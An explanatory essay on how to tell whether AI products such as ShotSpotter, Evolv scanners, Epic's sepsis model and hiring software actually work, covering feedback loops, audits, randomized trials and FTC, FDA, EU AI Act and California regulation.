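Daily use may not show whether a product works, even though it generates far more data than any trial before the purchase. Employers learn what happened to the applicants they hired, and police learn what happened on the streets they patrolled, but they learn much less about rejected applicants and unpatrolled streets. As a result, even software that picks at random can build up an impressive record.

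### Why a useless system can look successful

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company, and 600 of them would do the job well. The company buys software that recommends 100 applicants at random, and hires them all. About 60 turn out well, and the seller can truthfully report 60 good hires. Nobody finds out that about 540 of the 900 rejected applicants, the same 60%, would have done well too. Courts have this problem with tools that predict reoffending, because a defendant who stays in jail can't prove the prediction wrong.

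People may also correct the software's mistakes before the customer sees them. SoundThinking's ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones that alerts police to gunfire. When the software picks up a possible gunshot, an employee reviews the recording and confirms or changes the classification, ideally within a minute. The staff decide that most of these sounds aren't gunshots, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024). The police see only the remaining alerts, so they can't tell how often the software was right. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, cites a ShotSpotter analyst's testimony that classifications also change "per the instruction of the customer".

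An alarm can change the outcome it predicted. Suppose software correctly predicts that 30 patients will develop sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages the organs and can kill. If early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 20 of them, the hospital's records will show 10 correct alarms and 20 false ones.

A useless sepsis alarm can also look correct because doctors respond to it. Researchers often count a patient as septic if the organs begin to fail around the time doctors order a culture and antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, researchers using this definition would count the alarm as correct.

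Some products give answers that no later event will confirm or refute, such as call center software that scores a caller as 80% frustrated. A manager can check whether callers with high scores cancel their contracts more often, but that tests whether the score predicts cancellations, not whether it measures frustration. The best available check is to ask a random sample of callers how they felt. If the software's scores don't match the replies but human listeners' judgments do, the task is possible and the product fails at it. If the listeners can't match the replies either, the voice may not carry the information.

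Customer satisfaction is also weak evidence that a system works. Schools and venues with Evolv's weapons scanners report high satisfaction and successful detections, according to NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*. But they know only about the weapons the scanners found, so they don't complain about the ones that went through unnoticed.

### Patrols that confirm the forecast

Police find more crime where they patrol more, so crime-prediction software can create the evidence for its own forecasts. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of colored balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends an officer to the area it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same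 color goes into the urn.

Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of their visits to either area, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because of past patrols. Of the next 1,000 visits, about 600 go to A and 400 to B, which adds about 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The urn now holds 120 and 80, and after another 1,000 visits it holds 180 and 120. The records still put 60% of the crime in A, although both areas are equally dangerous. (Luck can shift the split, especially early on, but nothing pulls it toward 50%.)

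If the crime rates differ even slightly, one area eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn ends up sending every officer to B. This takes a very long time, because old records stay in the urn. In the faster version shown in the table, the software divides 10,000 visits a month using only the previous month's records.

| Month | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
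|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 550 |
| 2 | 4,762 | 5,238 | 476 | 576 |
| 3 | 4,525 | 5,475 | 452 | 602 |

If patrols matched crime, B would get 52% of the visits every month, but by month 26 it gets 92%. Anyone who checks the forecasts against the records will find that the software was right each month to expect more crime in B.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in two Oakland neighborhoods, using estimates of drug use. One neighborhood should have received 57% of the patrols, but under the urn model it eventually received all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

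The paper's remedy is to discard crime records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. If 90% of visits go to A, the police ignore 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With this change, the simulated urn came close to the right shares. Sending officers to areas at random would also work.

A feedback loop is therefore a fault in the product that engineers can repair. But the repair assumes that officers find crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true ones. Reweighting cannot supply crimes that nobody recorded. Random patrols would help to tell the two problems apart, because they show whether the forecasts match what officers find when the software does not influence where they go.

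### Checking a hospital alarm on other hospitals' patients

Many American hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals record what happens to patients whether or not an alarm goes off, so outsiders can test such a model at hospitals that played no part in building it, which is called external validation.

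In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Across several outside tests, its AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

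One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's output may have partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

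| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per correct warning of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The hospitals kept the old model running silently, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The old model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, and the new one did better everywhere. The new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors began to suspect sepsis.

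The last row of the table shows how much the model's success rate depends on the way one counts successes. The model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. A flagged patient counts as a success if sepsis follows at any time during the stay, but only 2% to 4% of the individual high scores came within four hours of sepsis. A hospital also can't simply copy another's threshold. Emory's threshold of 37, for example, would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

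Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Doctors may well recognize such patients without help, but a buyer should still know about them.

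The new model's alarms were live during the study, so they could have changed the outcomes. Sepsis rates stayed about the same as before at all four health systems, which suggests that the alarms neither prevented nor created many cases.

A better model using hospital records soon beat the old model, so the old model's errors were not the lowest possible. It is less clear how many of the new model's false alarms are avoidable. If experienced doctors could do much better with the same records, or if adding a new blood test sharply reduced the errors, there would still be room for improvement. As of August 2025, over 100 organizations were still using the old model.

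### Auditing the alerts

New York's police sent officers to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. The comptroller's auditors went through the records of what they found.

| Result of the visit | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Police confirmed a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Police found another cause, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Police could not confirm a shooting | 771 | 82% |

The largest group, with 771 alerts, contains an unknown number of real gunshots, because someone can fire into the air and leave no casings, victims or witnesses. The PPV was therefore between 13%, if all of these alerts were false, and 95%, if all were real. SoundThinking has claimed 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* correctly argues that the lack of a police report doesn't show that an alert was false, but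 it doesn't show that the alert was right either.

The police objected that evidence found later may confirm more shootings. They could not say how many, because they didn't record it.

The city's contract measured something else. It required a score of at least 90%, using the formula

score = alerts / (alerts + shootings without an alert).

Every false alarm improves this score. In February 2022, for example, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. If it had also sent 165 alerts for firecrackers, its score would have risen to 90%. A better measure would be the share of confirmed shootings that ShotSpotter detected. If police confirmed 20% of the 105 alerts, the highest share the auditors found in any month they sampled, ShotSpotter detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

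Even that figure depends on someone noticing the shootings the microphones missed. Chicago's police reported missed or mislocated shootings at least 575 times in 2023, according to Type Investigations (2024). In 2022 ShotSpotter missed 55 rounds of gunfire that wounded two men, because nearby sensors weren't working properly.

The audit found some benefits. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Officers also arrived 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a call about shots outdoors, though public data had suggested a difference of 5 minutes. But in the same month, officers spent about 427 hours at places where they could not confirm a shooting.

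Detecting gunshots is not an impossible task. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (2026) describes an experimental system that recognized 113 of 138 gunshots and correctly rejected 123 of 140 other sounds. The recordings therefore contain useful information. (With those error rates, only about a quarter of the alarms would be right if 1 loud bang in 20 were a gunshot.)

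We can't tell from the audit whether ShotSpotter works worse than this or whether the police can't confirm most real shootings. To find out, a city could fire guns safely and set off firecrackers at times and places it keeps secret from the company.

More complete investigations also narrow the range of possible PPVs. In San José, a rival system from Flock Safety sent 123 alerts in four months. The city confirmed 50% as gunfire and 34% as false, according to Wired's *The mystery of AI gunshot detection accuracy is finally unraveling* (2024). Depending on how many of the remaining 16% were gunfire, the PPV was between 50% and 66%, a much narrower range than New York's.

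In February 2025, New York City's comptroller refused to register the renewal of the ShotSpotter contract only because it broke procurement rules. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (New York City Comptroller, 2025) states that the audit was not a factor. Phoenix recently renewed a $6 million gunshot detection contract despite limited data on whether the technology is effective (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

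### A pilot that could not fail

New York's trial of Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations found no guns and raised nearly ten false alarms for every knife it found. At the trial's rate of false alarms per scan, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 false alarms. The police published the results in a four-sentence statement. ABC News noted that it left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused to be scanned.

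The scanners may have found no guns because nobody carried one or because they missed some. City Hall offered a third explanation, that the scanners had deterred people from bringing guns, according to amNY. By that reasoning, finding guns and finding none would both show that the scanners worked, so no result could count against them.

Plainclothes officers could have carried unloaded guns and knives through the scanners at random times. If they had carried 59 guns and the scanners had caught them all, the city could have been 95% confident that the scanners catch at least 95% of guns carried the same way. If the scanners had missed many, the product would have fallen short, but a better scanner might still succeed.

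The testers would compare the signals from weapons with those from the umbrellas, laptops and tools that riders carry, to find out whether any scanner of this type could reliably tell them apart. If the signals overlap heavily at every setting, the scanner needs another kind of input.

Even when a pilot's results are published, they may not affect the decision to deploy. Raji and colleagues mention that New York's transit agency went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

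### Letting chance make some decisions

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024. In May 2026, the University of Chicago Justice Project found that crime and police response times had not increased since then, according to McDevitt's *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call* (2026). The mayor took this as proof that the cancellation was right. The analysis also reported that police responded 4.2 minutes faster to the most urgent 911 calls. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) disputed that the analysis justified the decision.

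A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the microphones from everything else that changed, such as the number of officers on duty. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* makes a similar objection to one such comparison. The objection applies equally when crime falls after a city *buys* a system.

Chicago is preparing to test a possible replacement, and its voters backed the return of gunshot detection in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The city could settle much of the argument by installing the microphones everywhere it plans to, but sending alerts to each police district only in randomly chosen weeks. The system would still record alerts in the other weeks. Hospital records would then show how soon gunshot victims got help with and without the alerts.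 With the weeks chosen at random, a difference could not be due to the season or a new police chief.

Such a trial might show that the system detects gunfire well but doesn't do what the city wants. A study of Chicago and Kansas City found that ShotSpotter got officers to shootings faster but did not make the public safer, according to Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime*.

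Hospitals can do the same with alarms. In a trial published in 2017, David Shimabukuro and colleagues randomly assigned 142 intensive care patients in San Francisco to the hospital's usual sepsis alarm, either alone or with a machine learning model from another company, Dascena. Of the 75 patients with only the usual alarm, 16 died, compared with 6 of the 67 with both. The trial was small and some of the researchers worked for Dascena, so it needs repeating. But it measured survival, which an AUC does not measure.

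Random decisions can also show how rejected applicants would have performed. The company that hired 100 people on the software's advice could hire another 100 at random from those the software rejected. If about 60 of them do well too, the recommendations were worthless. To prove that no software could choose better, the company would also need evidence that nothing in the applications is related to later performance. If a structured interview predicted performance, that would be evidence that better inputs exist.

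Randomization is hard to defend when one option is clearly better. A hospital, for example, shouldn't switch off an alarm that it knows saves lives. But when nobody knows yet whether a product works, giving it to everyone is also an experiment, just without a comparison group.

### What incident databases miss

Journalists and researchers collect reports of AI failures in public databases, such as the one Raji and colleagues used for their taxonomy. These reports can warn buyers about problems other customers have had. For example, Michigan's MIDAS software falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

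Most failures never become incidents in this sense, because somebody has to notice the error, connect it to the software and persuade a journalist or a database editor to record it. An applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved. Hospital staff can't tell from a sepsis alarm's silence that it has missed a patient, and counting the patients Epic's first model missed required a study of hospital records.

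The number of reports is also a poor guide to the error rate. MIDAS could appear as a single incident even though it made 20,000 false accusations, and a product with ten reports may have made ten mistakes in a thousand uses or in ten million. A popular product used in public will attract more reports than a worse one that a few landlords use in private.

An incident report alone can't show that a task is impossible. The state could establish after an investigation that people like Russell had not committed fraud, so MIDAS had failed. But if investigators could not have told honest claimants from dishonest ones using only the files that MIDAS used, no software could have done so from those files. The state would then have needed more information before it accused anyone.

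### Records to require from the first day

New York's auditors had to match two sets of police data by hand to estimate how long officers spent on unconfirmed alerts. Before the system goes into use, a buyer should therefore agree with the seller on which records to keep.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and date of every change | Linking a change in the error rate to an update or a new setting |
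| Every raw output and the input behind it, before anyone edits them | Separating the software's errors from the corrections by staff |
| What people did after each output, and when | Finding outcomes that the alarm may have changed |
| The outcome, with "unknown" as a separate answer and later updates | Calculating the lowest and highest possible PPV |
| A random sample of cases that the system did not flag, with their outcomes | Estimating how many true cases it misses |
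| Which decisions chance made, and which used the system | Comparing results with and without it |
| Misses and complaints from any source | Finding errors that the system's own log can't contain |
| Refusals, exclusions and hours when the system was down | Checking whom the results leave out |
| Staff time for each alarm | Calculating what false alarms cost |

Buyers are most likely to skip the sample of unflagged cases, because it means investigating people or places that seem fine. Even a small sample can be useful. Suppose a hospital's software flags 1,000 of 20,000 patients, and 200 of them have the disease. The hospital then examines 500 randomly chosen patients from the other 19,000 as carefully as it examined the flagged ones, and finds 5 more cases. This suggests that the software missed about 190 cases and catches roughly half. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 5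 cases, and the true number missed could be anywhere from about 60 to about 440. Without the sample, though, the hospital would know only about the 200 cases the software found.

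## Who has to prove that a product works?

Trials and careful records cost money, and the law can decide who pays for them and when. It can let a company sell a product without prior approval but require the company to hold evidence for what it advertises. It can require the company to show that the product works before anyone buys it. It can also ban a use regardless of the evidence.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a product works. An untested product stays on sale if critics have to prove that it doesn't work, but stays off the market if the seller has to prove that it does. No test can settle whether software detects a trait that nobody can measure, such as criminality, so whichever side has to supply the proof will lose the dispute.

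### Evidence before advertising

American law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since the 1970s the FTC has taken this to mean that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises "tests show 98% accuracy" needs at least to have tests that show this.

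The FTC can therefore accuse a seller of making a false claim or of making one without enough evidence. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), several recent cases rest on missing evidence. The second accusation is useful against sellers of products that can't work, because the agency doesn't have to prove that the task is impossible, or even test the product. For example, the seller of a lottery app that promises better odds can't have sound evidence for that promise if the draws are fair.

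In 2024 Sharma found that the FTC had warned companies about exaggerated AI claims but had not yet acted against a company for a false claim about what its product could do. By May 2026, DLA Piper had counted 13 FTC cases since 2024 over deceptive claims about AI.

The FTC brought one case against IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems. The company advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, "zero gender or racial bias", and a safeguard that no photo or video could fool. It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The software ranked outside the top 100 for accuracy in tests by the US standards agency NIST, according to Mondaq.

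"Zero bias" may be impossible, depending on how one measures bias, and a promise that nothing can fool a system is as risky as a promise to detect all weapons. The FTC didn't have to decide whether either claim could be true, because it alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence. The final order, from January 2025, bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable testing".

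Air AI sold a telephone agent that was supposed to replace sales staff. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company advertised "infinite memory, perfect recall". No machine has infinite memory, but the complaint focuses on simpler failures. The agent often couldn't place calls to businesses, schedule appointments or take down an email address. One customer spent months trying to get it to answer questions about a few floor plans, but it still made up answers. All of these tasks are possible, so the failures are evidence only about Air AI's product.

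The FTC alleged that Air AI's customers had lost roughly $19 million. Under a settlement announced in March 2026, the company's operators have to pay $50,000, or about a quarter of a cent for each dollar of alleged losses. According to the FTC, they can't afford the full $18 million judgment. An evidence rule is often enforced only after customers have paid, and by then the money may be gone.

Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" was supposed to pick up conversations through phones and other smart devices and use them to target advertisements. The FTC says the service used no voice data, and that Cox and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The FTC announced final orders on August 27, 2026. The orders last 20 years, and the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations (PPC Land, 2026).

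The orders also require the companies to keep any test or study that casts doubt on an advertising claim until five years after they last use the claim. This would be a good rule for other sellers too. A company that tests a worthless product ten times may get one good result by luck, and an investigator who sees only that result can't tell it was luck.

### What the withdrawn order was about

In December 2025 the FTC withdrew a year-old order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. The order had banned Rytr from offering a service that writes customer reviews, because users might post fake ones. The FTC had not alleged in its original complaint that anyone published the reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the ban burdened innovation.

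The withdrawal hardly affects products that can't do their advertised task, because the concern about Rytr was that its software could write reviews. The FTC also said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy, aimed mainly at companies that secretly steer their systems' answers toward ideological goals. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) points out that the statement also covers ordinary errors. Under the proposal, a wrong answer does not necessarily break the law, but a company that misstates how likely wrong answers are may be deceiving its customers. A company could therefore legally sell a chatbot that sometimes invents court cases, but might break the law by advertising that it never does.

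### Promises too vague to test

A rule that requires sellers to have evidence works only if their advertisements make claims that evidence could refute. Evidence could refute "detects anger with 95% accuracy", but not "understand your team like never before". American lawyers call vague boasts "puffery", and the law mostly tolerates them. A seller whose product can't work can therefore avoid legal trouble by making vague boasts instead of measurable claims.

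The FTC considers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. A video that shows the label "angry" appearing beside a worker's face makes a factual claim even if the narrator never mentions accuracy.

A seller may also have good evidence for a different claim, such as that its software agrees with human observers on 90% of faces. If employers take this to mean that the software can detect how people feel, the FTC would have to show that employers misunderstood the claim, which is harder than checking the 90% figure.

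Sharma also points out that the FTC has no authority over police departments and other government bodies. It can stop a company from making false claims to a police force, but it can't stop the police from using the product.

### Proof before sale

Regulators of medical devices can demand evidence before a product is sold. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk device must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is reasonably safe and effective for a stated use. The same applies to many new types of device.

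In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. To test it, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They decided in advance that the software had to detect the disease in more than 85% of the people who had it and rule it out in more than 82.5% of those who didn't. The results were 87% and 91%. Specialists at a separate center determined who had the disease, using more detailed images than the software received.

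A company that wanted the same kind of authorization for software meant to detect criminality would have to explain how anyone could establish the right answers. If it couldn't, the product would stay off the market, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the task is impossible.

For most AI devices, makers take an easier route by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This often requires no new trial with patients. If the older device never had strong evidence behind it, the new one may not either.

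The EU's AI Act sets requirements that many products outside medicine must also meet before sale. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and many police tools. Sellers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and sellers must state that level in the instructions.

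The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties and gave AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, another year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A buyer should check which date now applies before assuming that a seller has met any of these duties.

Even once the duties apply, sellers will check their own compliance for most uses on the list, without outside review, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy. The list includes lie detectors for police and border guards, so the seller of a system like iBorderCtrl could report its accuracy on volunteers who pretended to lie and call that accuracy appropriate. An inspector might later reject the figure, but the Act regulates AI lie detectors as risky products, not as products that may be unable to work.

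A review before sale stops an impossible product only if the reviewer asks where the answers used to test it came from. A reviewer who accepts the seller's labels as correct will approve software that predicts them, even if those labels are wrong.

### Bans on reading emotions at work

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The first draft, from 2021, would mostly have required employers and schools to tell people about the software. According to Sharma, civil society groups objected that this would legitimize a practice with little or no scientific basis.

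The final Act gives two main reasons in its preamble. It expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, three of the problems that Barrett and colleagues had examined in 2019. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse. (Sharma describes an exception for criminal investigations, but in the final text that exception belongs to a separate duty to inform people about emotion recognition.)

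California followed in 2026 with AB 1883, which bans AI surveillance that infers employees' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). An earlier, broader draft, summarized in the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), also covered inferences from the way a person walks and some uses of facial recognition. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, as reported in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027.

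| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey the ban | Sellers and users | Employers |
| Where | Work and education | Work |
| From which data | Biometric data such as faces and voices, according to the Commission's guidelines | Any data a surveillance tool collects, including messages |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Some aviation, space, military and security work under federal rules or contracts |
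| Highest penalty | €35 million, or 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more | $500 per violation, besides other remedies |

The Californian law is broader than the European one in that an employer can't avoid it by analyzing emails instead of faces. But it protects only employees, so it doesn't seem to cover software that scores job applicants on video. It also doesn't define "emotional state", so a seller could rename its anger score an "engagement" score and argue that engagement isn't an emotion.

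The wording on safety is unclear too. The law says it doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, reads this as allowing safety tools only if they don't infer emotions or collect neural data. An employer could argue that the comma makes safety a separate exception.

### Does a ban need proof of impossibility?

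Legislators who want to ban a product because it can never work have to agree that it can never work. Sharma considers reaching that agreement one of the main obstacles to such laws in the United States. For example, people's views on whether predictive policing works depend partly on what they think of the police.

Neither emotion ban required this agreement. The EU's reasons include the imbalance of power, which would remain even if the software worked perfectly. AB 1883 contains no finding about the science. Similarly, the FTC said that Active Listening would have broken the law even if it had worked, because the companies lacked proper consent to use people's conversations.

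Some products do more harm when they work than when they fail. The AI Act bans using biometric data to infer sexual orientation, even though photographs from a dating site did contain some information about it. A ban that depended on the task being impossible would weaken each time the software improved.

Sharma warns critics against making a technology sound more capable than it is. Senator Jeff Merkley, for example, worried in 2021 that governments could use emotion recognition to spot dissidents very accurately. Such a warning could lead to a ban on the software at protests while encouraging employers to believe that it works. Critics can avoid this problem by arguing both that the software mislabels people when it fails and that, when it works, it exposes feelings they have a right to keep private.

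### What a ban can block

Critics of bans usually object that they stop research and useful products along with the bad ones. The Brookings Institution gave this reason for opposing a complete ban on emotion recognition. California's law could have this effect because it has no medical exception. A hospital that offered its nurses an app to detect burnout from their voices might break the law, even if every nurse wanted the app.

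A ban on using a product doesn't have to stop anyone from studying it. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, and AB 1883 restricts only what employers do to their employees. Researchers can still pay volunteers to wear microphones and report their feelings during the day, and film studios can still measure how audiences react.

This reply is mostly right, but volunteers in a study may behave differently from workers who are hiding their annoyance from a manager. If software could detect that annoyance, the trial needed to prove it might be illegal. Legislators can reduce this problem by reviewing bans regularly. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs changing.

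To justify lifting the ban at work, a seller should have to test its software at workplaces that played no part in building it, and show that the results match what workers there privately report about their feelings. The seller should also have to show that the software gives employers useful information that an anonymous questionnaire doesn't. Until then, the ban does little harm to honest employers, because they can still ask their staff how they feel.

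A law can also leave software legal but limit what its output can justify. SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1883, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to Xinhua, an employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision using relevant supporting information.

Suppose software labels a worker dishonest. Under this rule the employer needs other evidence, such as a falsified expense report, so nobody has to settle whether software can detect dishonesty. The protection depends on how seriously the manager looks for that evidence. A manager who already trusts the score may accept a weak excuse for a dismissal, and the worker would then have to challenge the decision.
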